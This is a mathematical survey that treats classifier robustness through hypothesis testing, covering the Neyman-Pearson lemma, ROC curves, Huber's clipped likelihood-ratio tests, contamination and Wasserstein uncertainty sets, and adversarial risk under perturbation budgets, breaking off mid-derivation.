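# Hypothesis testing as a tool for analysing the robustness of machine-learning classifiers

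## What are the two errors of a test, and how does a classifier make them?

Hypothesis testing is the branch of statistics that deals with using an observation to choose between two explanations of how it arose. A machine-learning classifier with two categories makes the same kind of choice when it assigns an input, such as an image or an email, to one class or the other. Its robustness is how well it stays accurate when somebody deliberately alters the inputs, or when the inputs come from a different source than the training examples. Testing theory helps analyse robustness because it gives limits that hold for every possible classifier, and because it separates two kinds of mistake that a single accuracy figure combines.

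The theory is older than machine learning; the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published its central result in 1933. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, Abraham Wald generalised the approach in 1939, and engineers used his ideas during the Second World War to interpret noisy radar signals. Early researchers in pattern recognition then borrowed the radar theory. One of them, Highleyman, proposed replacing a decision rule's unknown error rate with its average error on a sample, which Hardt and Recht consider the origin of machine learning as practised today.

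### A test and its errors

A binary test decides between two hypotheses about an observation x. The null hypothesis, H0, is that x came from a distribution P₀, and the alternative hypothesis, H1, is that it came from P₁. The test is a rule that gives, for every possible x, a probability φ(x) of deciding H1. Usually φ(x) is 0 or 1, but the definition also allows choosing at random in doubtful cases.

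Such a rule can go wrong in two ways. A Type I error is a decision for H1 when H0 is true, and its probability is α. A Type II error is a decision for H0 when H1 is true, and its probability is β. The power of the test is 1 - β, the probability of deciding H1 when H1 is indeed true. Writing E₀ and E₁ for averages over P₀ and P₁,

α = E₀[φ(x)] and β = 1 - E₁[φ(x)].

A two-class classifier is a test in this sense, with one class as H0 and the other as H1. Machine-learning researchers call α the false-positive rate, β the miss rate or false-negative rate, and the power the true-positive rate, sensitivity or recall. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, argued that measuring how far two distributions differ and minimising the expected loss of a classifier are fundamentally the same problem, so results about one carry over to the other.

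The overall error rate of a classifier is a weighted sum, π₀α + π₁β, where the prior probabilities π₀ and π₁ are the shares of the two classes in the population. Rigollet and Tong (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, point out that this sum is often the wrong thing to minimise because one error can be far worse than the other, as overlooking a malignant tumour is far worse than flagging a benign one. They instead fix a ceiling for α and then make β as small as possible. Neyman and Pearson originally formulated the problem this way in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They compared the choice to a problem that Laplace had studied, how many votes in a court of judges should be needed to convict a prisoner. The answer depends on whether it is more serious to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one. They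 held that mathematics could show how to control the two risks, but that the investigator had to choose the balance between them.

Both rates describe long-run behaviour. Neyman and Pearson doubted that any test based on probability could by itself show whether a particular hypothesis was true, so they offered rules that would keep users from being wrong too often. Similarly, a spam filter with a false-positive rate of 1% wrongly flags about 1% of legitimate emails over the long run. This rate alone does not give the probability that a flagged email is spam, which also depends on how common spam is.

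The 1933 paper also distinguishes between simple and composite hypotheses, which matters a great deal for robustness. A simple hypothesis specifies one distribution completely, such as the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A composite hypothesis allows more than one, such as any normal distribution with mean 0, whatever its standard deviation. "This is an ordinary photograph of a cat" might count as a simple hypothesis if anyone could write down the distribution of such photographs. "This is a photograph of a cat that somebody has tampered with" is composite because there are many ways to tamper with a photograph.

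### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

Let p₀ and p₁ be the densities of P₀ and P₁. The likelihood ratio of an observation is

L(x) = p₁(x) / p₀(x),

so a value of 20 means that the density at x is twenty times as high under H1 as under H0. A likelihood-ratio test decides H1 when L(x) exceeds some threshold t and H0 when it falls below.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma applies to two simple hypotheses. For any permitted Type I error α, if t is set so that the likelihood-ratio test has Type I error exactly α, then no other test with Type I error at most α has a smaller Type II error. With discrete data, L(x) may equal t with positive probability, and the test then has to decide ties at random. Rigollet and Tong's test decides H1 at a tie with probability (α - P₀(L > t)) / P₀(L = t), which makes the total Type I error exactly α.

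The proof is an exchange argument, short enough to give in full. Let A be the set of observations on which the likelihood-ratio test decides H1, and let B be the same set for a rival test with the same Type I error, so that P₀(A) = P₀(B) = α. Set aside the observations that belong to both. The leftover parts, A∖B and B∖A, still have equal probability under H0. Everything in A∖B has a likelihood ratio of at least t, and everything in B∖A lies outside A and so has a ratio of at most t. Therefore

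P₁(A∖B) ≥ t·P₀(A∖B) = t·P₀(B∖A) ≥ P₁(B∖A).

Adding the shared part back to both ends gives P₁(A) ≥ P₁(B), so the likelihood-ratio test has at least as much power as its rival. If the rival has a smaller Type I error, the equality in the middle becomes "greater than or equal to" and the conclusion still holds. Each observation placed in the "decide H1" set adds p₀(x) to the Type I error and p₁(x) to the power. The most powerful test therefore adds observations in decreasing order of p₁(x)/p₀(x) until the Type I error reaches α.

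A poorly chosen statistic makes a test miss a real difference more often, and Neyman and Pearson calculated how much more often in one case. Five measurements come from a normal distribution with a known mean, and the question is whether its standard deviation is σ₀ or larger. The most powerful test uses the average squared deviation from the known mean. A statistician might instead use the ordinary sample variance, which takes deviations from the sample's own mean. With α at 0.01 and a true standard deviation of 2σ₀, the most powerful test misses the difference 42% of the time and the variance test 49%; at 3σ₀ the figures are 11% and 17%.

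Hardt and Recht give a second proof, which they credit to Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, and it explains where the threshold should sit. For any likelihood-ratio test there is a set of costs under which that test has the lowest expected cost of all rules. If correct decisions cost nothing, the matching threshold is

t = (π₀ × cost of a false positive) / (π₁ × cost of a miss).

The threshold rises when positives are rarer or false alarms are more serious, but the ranking of the observations does not change. When the two mistakes are equally serious, the rule is to choose the class with the higher posterior probability, as most classifiers try to do.

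The lemma depends on two conditions, and most of the difficulties in applying it to robustness come from one or the other.

The first condition is that P₀ and P₁ are fixed and known. In machine learning they are almost never known. Rigollet and Tong note that nobody can compute the optimal test from data alone, since it requires both densities. Writing down a probability density over images of cats, an example from Hardt and Recht, seems no easier than recognising a cat. A composite alternative, which allows more than one P₁, also breaks the condition, though a single best test may still exist. Neyman and Pearson tested whether the mean of a normal population with known variance equals a₀. If every alternative has a larger mean, the test that rejects when the sample mean is too high is best against all of them. If the mean may be larger or smaller, no single test is best, because the most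 powerful test against larger means has hardly any power against smaller ones.

The second condition is that the rule may be any function of the observation. A neural network of a given size cannot represent every function, and training may not find the best one it can represent. The lemma still bounds the performance of such a classifier, but the classifier may not be able to attain that bound.

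### ROC curves and trade-off functions

Moving the threshold t lowers one error and raises the other, and two kinds of plot are commonly used to show this trade-off. One is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) describes it in testing terms as a plot of power against Type I error. By the lemma, the likelihood ratio's curve lies on or above that of every other score. The likelihood ratio's curve runs from (0, 0), where the test never decides H1, to (1, 1), where it always does. It never falls below the diagonal, because deciding at random without using x already gives equal true-positive and false-positive rates. It is also concave, because choosing at random between two tests can reach any point on the line segment between them,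 so the best curve cannot fall below that segment.

The trade-off function comes from research on privacy. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, considered an attacker who sees the output of a statistical analysis and wants to know which of two datasets, differing in one person's record, went into it. They described the attacker's difficulty by

T(α) = the smallest β of any test whose Type I error is at most α.

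A high T means that the two distributions are hard to tell apart, which is desirable in privacy but undesirable for a classifier that has to separate two classes.

The trade-off curve and the ROC curve contain the same information, because the best achievable true-positive rate for each α is 1 - T(α). Mullhaupt and Peng (2025), in *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences*, describe the graph of T, which is the lower boundary of the achievable error pairs, as the best possible ROC curve turned upside down. Dong and colleagues also showed that a function T is the trade-off function for some pair of distributions exactly when it is convex, continuous and non-increasing, and T(α) never exceeds 1 - α.

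The lowest achievable Type II error is only guaranteed to change continuously with the limit on Type I error if the choice of decision rule is unrestricted. Rigollet and Tong constructed a family of classifiers, the weighted averages of two given ones, in which every member with a Type I error strictly below α has a Type II error at least α above the lowest in the family. Slightly lowering the limit on false positives can therefore cause a jump in misses. Such a jump in a real system reflects the family of classifiers, and not necessarily the data.

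A trained classifier has its own ROC curve, which lies on or below the best one. *Optimal Symmetries in Binary Classification* (2024) gives the condition for matching the best curve everywhere, which is that the score must be a monotonic function of the likelihood ratio. The logarithm of L and the posterior probability of the class both meet this condition. This somewhat relaxes the first condition of the lemma, since a classifier can be optimal without explicitly estimating the two densities, provided it ranks inputs in the right order.

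Researchers often summarise the ROC curve by the area under it (AUC), which equals the probability that a random observation from P₁ scores higher than a random one from P₀, with ties counted as half. The true likelihood ratio has the largest AUC of any score, and *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) uses this ratio to define a measure of separation between two distributions. The AUC can mislead as a summary of one classifier. Hardt and Recht draw two ROC curves with equal areas, but at a false-positive rate of 10%, one reaches a true-positive rate of 80% and the other only 50%.

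### Two Gaussian classes

For normal distributions with equal variance all of this has a closed form. Let P₀ and P₁ have means μ₀ < μ₁ and common standard deviation σ, and let d = (μ₁ - μ₀)/σ be the distance between the means in standard deviations. The logarithm of L(x) is a straight line rising with x, so the likelihood-ratio test amounts to a cutoff on x itself. Place the cutoff z standard deviations above μ₀. Then α = 1 - Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and the cutoff sits z - d standard deviations from μ₁, so that β = Φ(z - d). Eliminating z gives

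β = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 - α) - d).

The distance d is the only quantity that matters. Doubling both the gap and the spread changes nothing.

For example, a classifier might give each input a score x that is normally distributed with variance 1, around -1.5 for class -1 and around +1.5 for class +1. The means are then d = 3 standard deviations apart. If the classes are equally common and H0 is class -1, the log-likelihood ratio is 3x. With the cutoff at 0, both error rates equal Φ(-1.5), or 6.7%. Dong and colleagues give the same pair, rounded to 0.07, for Gaussians three standard deviations apart. Lowering the false positive rate α raises the miss rate, which is 8.8% at α = 5%, 25% at 1%, and 54% at 0.1%. The AUC is 0.983, which gives little indication of the 54% miss rate at α = 0.1%.

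Could a cleverer rule do better than 6.7% on average? The answer comes from the total variation distance, TV, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. If a test decides H1 on the set A, then

α + β = P₀(A) + 1 - P₁(A) = 1 - [P₁(A) - P₀(A)].

The bracket can never exceed TV, and it equals TV when A contains the observations whose likelihood ratio is above 1. Hence α + β ≥ 1 - TV, with equality for the likelihood-ratio test at t = 1, and coin tosses do not help. With equal priors the average error is half of α + β, so its lowest possible value is

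(1 - TV) / 2.

For two Gaussians, TV = 2Φ(d/2) - 1, which is 0.866 at d = 3, and the lowest error is again 6.7%. No classifier that uses only these scores can have a lower error, however much data or computing power its developers have. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) concludes from the lemma that the lower bound reaches zero only when the two distributions do not overlap.

For any priors π₀ and π₁, equal or not, the lowest average error is the minimum of π₀α + π₁T(α) over all α. Mullhaupt and Peng show that knowing this minimum for every choice of priors is equivalent to knowing the whole trade-off curve. If class +1 made up only 1% of the inputs in the example, the best cutoff would move to about 1.53 and the average error would fall to 0.63%, but the classifier would miss 51% of class +1. A low average error is therefore not enough to show that a classifier is safe when the rare class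 is the dangerous one.

### Perturbations, shift and five ways to use a test

An adversarial perturbation is a change made to an input to cause a wrong decision, usually one so small that a person would still give the input its original label. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance the adversary may move the input. For an image, the distance might be the largest change to any pixel or the Euclidean length of the whole change. In the Gaussian example, the adversary can move a score by at most ε = 0.5. A score of 0.3 can therefore move to -0.2, on the other side of the cutoff, but a score of 0.6 cannot cross it.

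The effect of a budget depends on the spread of the data. A budget of 0.5 would have little effect on scores with a standard deviation of 50. Mullhaupt and Peng make a related point about the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. For two Gaussians of equal variance, this distance is the gap between the means, whatever their standard deviation, but the errors of the best test depend on the ratio of that gap to the standard deviation.

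Distribution shift is a change in the distribution of inputs between training and use. It can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner or customers start to write in a different style. Nobody has to intend harm, and there may be no limit on how much any single input changes.

Researchers bring tests to bear on these problems in five ways, which differ in what the hypotheses are about.

| Use | H0 | H1 | Who sets the distributions |
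|---|---|---|---|
| Class | The input belongs to class -1 | The input belongs to class +1 | The two populations determine them; an adversary may then alter both within the budget |
| Certification | A noisy input comes from noise centred on the original input | It comes from noise centred on a perturbed input | The defender chooses the noise; the adversary chooses only the new centre |
| Detection | The input is clean | Somebody has attacked the input | The ordinary data source determines H0; the attacker chooses H1 |
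| Shift | New data follow the old distribution | New data follow a different one | Circumstances; usually nobody knows the new distribution |
| Auditing | The model is robust: its failure rate is within a stated limit | Its failure rate exceeds the limit | The auditor chooses how to draw the trials; the model determines how often it fails |

How much of the lemma applies depends largely on the last column. Certification comes closest to meeting its conditions, because the defender can choose noise with a known formula, as in randomised smoothing (classifying many noisy copies of an input and returning the most frequent answer). In auditing, each trial has a simple outcome, failure or no failure, but the failure rate is unknown and both hypotheses are composite. An auditor who most wants to avoid falsely declaring a classifier robust should swap H0 and H1, so that the limit on Type I error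 applies to that mistake. In detection and shift, H1 is not specified in advance, and in detection it is chosen by an opponent who may study the detector first.

When the hypotheses are classes and an adversary can alter the inputs, P₀ and P₁ each become a set of candidate distributions. The natural step is to look for the least favourable distributions, the pair that is hardest to tell apart. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) recounts that Peter Huber found this pair for sets defined by total variation distance.

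## What is the best test when the distributions are only roughly known?

Huber posed this problem in 1965. Each hypothesis has a nominal distribution, the analyst's best description of the data, but the observations may come from any distribution close to it. The analyst wants the minimax test, the one with the smallest worst-case error over all these distributions.

Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, set out Huber's two definitions of "close". Both use a contamination fraction η. In additive contamination, the candidates for H0 are all mixtures

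(1 - η)P₀ + ηR,

where R can be any distribution. A share η of the observations then comes from an unknown source, such as a faulty sensor. The other definition admits every distribution whose total variation distance from P₀ is at most η. This set is larger, because it also lets an adversary choose which part of P₀ the foreign mass replaces.

### How much contamination is too much?

With enough contamination, no test can work. Let M be the equal mixture of P₀ and P₁. Its TV distance from each of them is half of TV(P₀, P₁), so if TV(P₀, P₁) is at most 2η, M belongs to both neighbourhoods. When the data come from M, the two error probabilities of any test add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss, however many observations there are. If TV(P₀, P₁) exceeds 2η, the neighbourhoods have no member in common, by the triangle inequality.

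In the running example the TV distance is 0.866, so the neighbourhoods meet at η = 0.433. Under additive contamination they meet at a slightly larger η. A distribution in both neighbourhoods must have a density of at least (1 - η)max(p₀, p₁) everywhere. Since max(p₀, p₁) integrates to 1 + TV, such a distribution exists only if (1 - η)(1 + TV) ≤ 1, which here means η ≥ 0.464.

When η is below the limit, the cutoff at 0 has a worst-case error of 6.7% + η for a single observation, because a TV change of η can raise the probability of any event by at most η. No other rule has a lower worst-case average error with equal priors, because an adversary can reduce the TV distance between the two distributions by 2η. With η = 0.05, the lowest worst-case error is 11.7%.

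A strict limit on false positives is harder to guarantee under contamination. If a fraction η of the distribution is contaminated additively, an adversary who knows the rule can put all the contaminating mass where the rule decides H1, which raises the Type I error from α to (1 - η)α + η. With 5% contamination, no deterministic rule based on a single observation can guarantee a false-positive rate of 1% unless it never decides H1.

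### Why the ordinary test is fragile

The likelihood-ratio test has a more serious problem when it combines several observations from one source, such as seven photographs of the same object. If the observations are independent, their log-likelihood ratios add, and in the running example a score x contributes 3x to the sum. A typical score from class -1 is -1.5, which contributes -4.5, so six of them contribute -27. If the seventh score is 10, it contributes +30. The total is then +3, and the test chooses class +1 even though six of the seven observations favour class -1.

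A score of 10 is nearly impossible under either class, since it lies 8.5 standard deviations above the mean of class +1 and 11.5 above the mean of class -1. The likelihood ratio is enormous only because the density under class -1 is far smaller than the already tiny density under class +1. A broken sensor would explain the score better than either class does, but the ordinary test does not include that hypothesis.

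### The clipped likelihood ratio

Huber's test limits how much any one observation can contribute by clipping the likelihood ratio L(x) to the interval [t_l, t_u]. The most damaging possible contamination determines both limits.

Under additive contamination, an adversary who wants H0 to look like H1 has to leave the density (1 - η)p₀ in place but may add mass η anywhere. The most damaging place is where L is highest, since these observations count most towards H1. The adversary therefore adds mass there until the ratio has come down to a constant t_u. An adversary under H1 adds mass where L is lowest until the ratio has risen to t_l. The resulting densities are

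q₀ = (1 - η)p₀ where L ≤ t_u, and (1 - η)p₁/t_u where L > t_u;

q₁ = (1 - η)p₁ where L ≥ t_l, and (1 - η)t_l·p₀ where L < t_l.

Dividing q₁ by q₀ gives L in the middle region, t_u above it and t_l below it, which is exactly the clipped ratio. The clipped test is therefore the ordinary likelihood-ratio test between q₀ and q₁. The upper clip follows from the requirement that q₀ integrate to 1:

P₀(L ≤ t_u) + P₁(L > t_u)/t_u = 1/(1 - η).

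To see that this pair is least favourable, take any threshold t between the clips and any candidate Q for H0. Every candidate keeps at least a share 1 - η of P₀'s density, so

Q(L > t) ≤ 1 - (1 - η)P₀(L ≤ t).

The distribution with density q₀ attains this bound because it adds mass only where L exceeds t_u. It therefore gives the clipped test its largest Type I error at every threshold. The same argument with the hypotheses swapped shows that q₁ gives the largest Type II error. This pair is thus the worst case for the clipped test. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test does better against this pair, so the clipped test is minimax.

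The same pair of distributions is least favourable for any number of observations, because each clipped log ratio tends to be larger under q₀ than under any other candidate for H0, and so does the sum of these ratios.

For the running example with η = 0.05, the clips are about 12 and 1/12, which correspond to scores of +0.83 and -0.83. Each observation can now change the sum by at most 2.48. The six typical scores and the outlier give a sum of -6 × 2.48 + 2.48 = -12.4, so the test correctly decides for class -1.

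This protection discards some information, because about three quarters of the ordinary scores from class -1 also lie beyond the lower clip, where the test no longer distinguishes a fairly negative score from a very negative one. As η grows towards its limit, both clips approach 1 and the test becomes a majority vote on the sign of each score. However, clipping changes no decisions for a classifier that decides about one score at a time with a cutoff at 0.

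TV neighbourhoods lead to a clipped ratio too. Here the adversary can remove mass as well as add it. If A is the region where L exceeds t_u, the condition for the upper clip becomes

P₁(A) - η₁ = t_u × (P₀(A) + η₀),

where the two hypotheses may have different contamination fractions η₀ and η₁. Huber had assumed equal ones, and *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* supplies the formulas for unequal ones. It also compares the two kinds of neighbourhood for Gaussians with means -1 and +1. A TV fraction of about 0.089 produces the same clips as an additive fraction of 0.1, so TV contamination is only slightly more damaging in that case.

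### When does a least favourable pair exist?

The proof above needed one candidate to be the worst at every threshold. Huber and Strassen showed in 1973 for which sets this is possible. Let v(A) be the largest probability that any candidate gives to the event A. For additive contamination, v(A) = (1 - η)P₀(A) + η for every non-empty A. The function v is a 2-alternating capacity if, among some technical conditions,

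v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B)

for all events A and B. If each hypothesis consists of all the distributions that stay below such a capacity, a least favourable pair exists. The inequality matters because the events "L exceeds t" are nested, each one containing those with higher thresholds. With a 2-alternating capacity, a single candidate can reach the maximum v for all events in a nested family at once.

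The theorem also covers subtractive contamination, in which somebody selectively deletes observations and the density can rise to at most (1 + η)p₀. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that the corresponding v is 2-alternating and derive the pair, which again yields a clipped ratio. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* had presented the same pair three months earlier, under the name of upper contamination, although Vallinayagam and colleagues find it surprising that nobody had derived it before them.

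Other natural sets have no such pair. One example is the set of distributions q whose Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from p₀ is at most a fixed amount. This divergence is the average of log(q/p₀) when the data come from q. In this set, the candidate that most raises the probability of an event multiplies p₀ by one constant inside the event and by another outside it. Changing the test's threshold changes the event, and so changes the worst candidate.

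*Robust Multi-Hypothesis Testing with Moment-Constrained Uncertainty Sets* (Magesh, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives a small counterexample. An observation takes the value 0, 1 or 2. Under H0 the probabilities are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.3, and H1 contains every distribution with a mean of at least 0.9. A least favourable distribution for H1 would have a mean of exactly 0.9, so its probabilities would be 0.1 + q, 0.9 - 2q and q. For q = 0.25, the value 1 has the highest likelihood ratio, and a test that decides H1 only when the observation is 1 has a power of 0.4. But H1 also contains the distribution (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), against which the same test has a power of only 0.2. For every q, H1 contains a distribution that rules out the candidate in this way.

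A minimax test still exists in this example for any given prior probabilities, but no single pair of distributions works for all thresholds and sample sizes. The analyst therefore has to solve a new problem whenever the priors or the number of observations change.

### KL, Wasserstein and moment sets

The choice of set should depend on what might be wrong with the nominal distribution. The table below gives measurements of two changes to class -1 in the running example. The first replaces 5% of the scores with draws from a normal distribution with mean 10 and variance 1. The second raises every score by 0.5, as an adversary might do by moving every input a little.

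| Measure of change | 5% of scores replaced | Every score raised by 0.5 | How to find the worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.20 | Formula, with two clips to solve for |
| KL divergence | 3.1 | 0.125 | Formula, with parameters from nonlinear equations; for large samples only |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.58 | 0.50 | Convex program over the training data |
| Change in the mean | 0.58 | 0.50 | Optimisation, exact if there are finitely many possible values |

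A small TV neighbourhood includes gross errors in a few observations but excludes a slight shift of all of them. A small KL neighbourhood does the reverse, because KL heavily penalises mass placed where the nominal density is tiny. Gül (2026) recounts in *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test* that Dabak and Johnson proposed KL sets to describe the smooth errors of an imperfect model and leave out abrupt contamination.

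Since KL sets have no least favourable pair in Huber's sense, researchers have tried two substitutes. Levy constructed a minimax test for a single observation that randomises some of its decisions, but the guarantee does not carry over to several observations. Gül instead looks for the pair against which the error falls most slowly as the number of observations n grows. For two fixed distributions the best average error falls roughly like ρⁿ, where

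ρ = the minimum over u between 0 and 1 of ∫ p₁(x)ᵘ p₀(x)¹⁻ᵘ dx.

Identical distributions have ρ = 1, and a smaller ρ means that errors vanish faster. Gül chooses the pair with the largest ρ and derives its form for KL sets and for the related α-divergences. Gül also proves that Dabak and Johnson's test is not minimax in this sense.

In the running example, ρ is 0.325 for the nominal classes and 0.594 for the least favourable pair under 5% additive contamination. The logarithms of these numbers differ by a factor of about 2.2, so in the worst case the clipped test needs a little over twice as many observations to reduce the error by the same amount.

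*From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, also by Gül, connects the two theories. If a test is minimax for every finite sample size, its least favourable pair also solves the large-sample problem. Such a pair maximises the integral above for every u, not only the minimising one. An analyst can therefore solve the large-sample problem numerically for several values of u. If the resulting pair changes with u, no finite-sample minimax test exists. Gül found such changes for moment sets, which agrees with the counterexample of Magesh and colleagues.

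Wasserstein sets are well suited to problems where the analyst has only a small training sample from each class. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Gao and Xie, 2021) uses the samples themselves as the nominal distributions, with equal probability on each training point. Huber's construction then fails because the likelihood ratio is undefined away from the training points and, unless the two samples share points, is zero or infinite at each of them. A KL neighbourhood of a sample doesn't solve this, because it contains only distributions on the same points. The Wasserstein distance depends on how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another, so a Wasserstein set can also include distributions with mass between the training points.

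Xie and colleagues show that the search for the worst pair need only consider the training points of both classes, even though mass could move anywhere. The adversary wants the two distributions to overlap as much as possible, and moving mass from two points to a place between them takes at least as much transport as moving all of it to one of the two points. Suppose each class has one training point, at -1.5 and +1.5, and each distribution may move a Wasserstein distance of 0.3. Each can then move 10% of its mass across the gap of 3, and the smallest worst-case sum of the two errors is 0.2. With more points, the calculation becomes a convex program whose size depends on the number of training points and not on the dimension of the data. The resulting pair is the worst for equally weighted errors, which is a weaker property than that of Huber's pair.

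Moment sets require only a few averages, such as the mean and variance, to be close to their values in the training data. Magesh and colleagues point out that sample moments are easy to compute and converge to their true values faster than the empirical distribution converges to the true one in Wasserstein distance. Their method handles more than two hypotheses. For continuous data, it solves a finite approximation of the problem, and they prove a bound on the resulting test's worst-case error.

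### How many observations does contamination cost?

Huber's formulas give the best test but do not directly show how many observations it needs, because the clips have to be found numerically. Vallinayagam and colleagues studied this number, called the sample complexity. They define it as the smallest n for which the worst-case sum of the two errors is at most 0.1. Up to constant factors, it equals 1/H², where H² is the squared Hellinger distance between the least favourable distributions q₀ and q₁. This squared distance is the sum over all x of (√q₀(x) - √q₁(x))².

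Contamination changes the sample complexity by at most a constant factor if η is at most one ninth of the squared Hellinger distance between the nominal distributions. In the running example the squared distance is 1.35, so this holds for contamination of up to 15%. Difficulties arise when the hypotheses are hard to tell apart even without contamination.

For such hypotheses, a minute increase in η can multiply the required sample. The proof uses observations with three possible values and the nominal probabilities

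P₀ = (1/2 - 10η, 1/2 + 8η, 2η) and P₁ = (1/2, 1/2, 0).

The third value is rare, but it never occurs under P₁, so seeing it once rules out P₁. An adversary with a TV fraction of exactly η can remove this evidence by giving the third value probability η under both hypotheses. The test must then rely on the small differences in the other two values, and it needs on the order of 1/η² observations. If the fraction is smaller by δ = η¹⁺ᵗ, for some t between 0 and 1/2, the third value still has different probabilities under the two hypotheses, η + δ and η - δ. Because of this difference, the test needs only on the order of 1/η¹⁺²ᵗ observations. As η shrinks, δ/η tends to 0, but the ratio of the two sample sizes grows without limit.

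The theorem describes the limit of very small η. According to the formulas, a 1% change in contamination at η = 10⁻⁸ alters the sample size by a factor of about 160, but the smaller of the two samples already has on the order of 10¹² observations. At η = 1%, even halving the contamination raises H² only from 0.0065 to 0.0102. Other distributions may behave worse at realistic levels, but the sample size can never increase more than quadratically as long as η is at most a quarter of TV(P₀, P₁). The main consequence is theoretical, since the possibility of sudden jumps makes it unlikely that a simple formula in P₀, P₁ and η would give the sample complexity.

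### What happens if η is wrong?

In practice nobody knows η exactly. Overestimating it is safe, because the neighbourhood for a larger η contains the one for a smaller η. However, the analyst then uses a larger sample than necessary, and because of the jumps just described, the excess can be large even for a slight overestimate.

Underestimating η can be much worse. Vallinayagam and colleagues take the same three-valued example and calibrate the clipped test to a fraction slightly below the true η. The third value still counts as evidence for H0 in this test. The adversary, who can use the full η, makes the third value appear under H1 often enough that the average log ratio favours H0. By the law of large numbers, the probability of deciding H0 when H1 is true then tends to 1 as the sample grows.

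Here too, a slight underestimate causes the failure only when η is very small. With TV contamination in this example, the test breaks down at η = 10⁻⁴ if the analyst's figure is about 27% too low, but at η = 1% only if it is more than 90% too low. Still, the two mistakes have such different consequences that an analyst should calibrate to the highest plausible η.

The analyst may also be wrong about the kind of contamination. In the three-valued example, a test needs on the order of 1/η² observations under TV contamination at level η, but only on the order of 1/η under additive contamination at the same level. Doubling the additive fraction removes this difference, and Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that it does so for every pair of distributions, up to constant factors in the sample size. For subtractive contamination, the fraction must be slightly more than doubled.

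Huber's model also assumes that the adversary fixes a contaminated distribution before the data are drawn. An adaptive adversary sees the whole sample, then replaces a share η of the observations. Seeing the sample does not make the adversary much more powerful. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that, for any fixed c > 0, the sample complexity against an adaptive adversary at level η lies, up to constant factors, between those against non-adaptive adversaries at levels (1 - c)η and (1 + c)η.

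Clipping explains the upper limit, because replacing one observation can change the sum of clipped log ratios by at most log t_u - log t_l, which is about 5 in the running example. An ordinary adversary with a slightly larger fraction will usually make at least as many changes of this full size as an adversary who has seen the data, so a test that withstands the ordinary adversary also withstands the other. However, where the sample complexity jumps between η and (1 + c)η, protection against an adversary who has seen the data may still require a far larger sample.

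## What is the lowest error any classifier can reach against small input changes?

Huber's adversary controls a small share of the observations and can put them anywhere. An adversary with a perturbation budget can change every input, but none by more than ε. Neither kind of attack includes the other. In the running example, an adversary who rounds every score to the nearest whole number moves none of them by more than 0.5. But the rounded scores have a discrete distribution whose total variation (TV) distance from the original is 1, so no contamination fraction below 1 covers this attack. Replacing 5% of class -1 with scores around 10, as in the earlier example, is only a small change in TV distance, but it requires moving scores by more than ten units. Finding the lowest error under a perturbation budget therefore requires another kind of neighbourhood.

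### Moving inputs and moving distributions

The Wasserstein distance of the previous section is an average, so an adversary limited by it could leave most inputs alone and move a few a long way. The ∞-Wasserstein distance, W∞, depends on the longest move instead. A plan for moving the mass of a distribution P until it becomes Q is called a coupling. Formally, it is a joint distribution of pairs (x, x′) in which x follows P and x′ follows Q. W∞(P, Q) is the smallest δ for which some coupling moves no mass further than δ. For distributions on a line, W∞ is the largest gap between corresponding quantiles. Raising every score by 0.5 gives a W∞ distance of 0.5, while the 5% replacement gives 11.5.

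Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, proved that any classifier's worst-case risk is the same under two descriptions of the adversary. In one, the adversary moves each input by at most ε. In the other, the adversary replaces each class distribution with any distribution within W∞ distance ε of it.

The proof shows that an adversary who moves each input by at most ε, perhaps at random, can be converted into one who replaces each class's distribution with another within W∞ distance ε, and vice versa. In the first direction, the pairs of original and moved inputs form a coupling with no move longer than ε, so the moved inputs of each class have a distribution within W∞ distance ε of the original. The risk is the same in both descriptions because it depends only on the label and the moved input. Conversely, for any distribution within W∞ distance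 ε of a class's distribution, a limiting argument shows that some coupling of the two has no move longer than ε. The adversary can then perturb each input x by drawing x′ from the coupling's conditional distribution given x.

The equivalence fails for the ordinary Wasserstein distance, which gives the adversary more power. Suppose the scores of class -1 are uniform between 0 and 1, class +1 always has the score 0, and the budget is 0.25. An adversary who must stay within the budget only on average can turn both classes into the uniform distribution between 0 and 0.5, so no classifier does better than random guessing. An adversary who must stay within it for every input can only confuse class +1 with the half of class -1 that lies below 0.5, and the lowest error is 25%. Pydi and Jog use the same two distributions with a budget of 0.75, but at that budget the second adversary can also merge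 the classes, because it can bring together any two scores up to 1.5 apart and these are at most 1 apart.

Because of the equivalence, classification under a perturbation budget is a robust test in Huber's sense, with W∞ balls as the two sets of candidates. It is also one of the cases in which a least favourable pair exists. Write A^ε for the set of all points within ε of A. The largest probability that any distribution in the ball around P gives to A is

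v(A) = P(A^ε),

since the adversary can move an input into A exactly when it starts within ε of A. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, showed that in Euclidean space v is a 2-alternating capacity, the condition in Huber and Strassen's theorem. The main inequality takes one line to check. Enlarging A ∪ B gives A^ε ∪ B^ε, and enlarging A ∩ B gives a set inside A^ε ∩ B^ε, so

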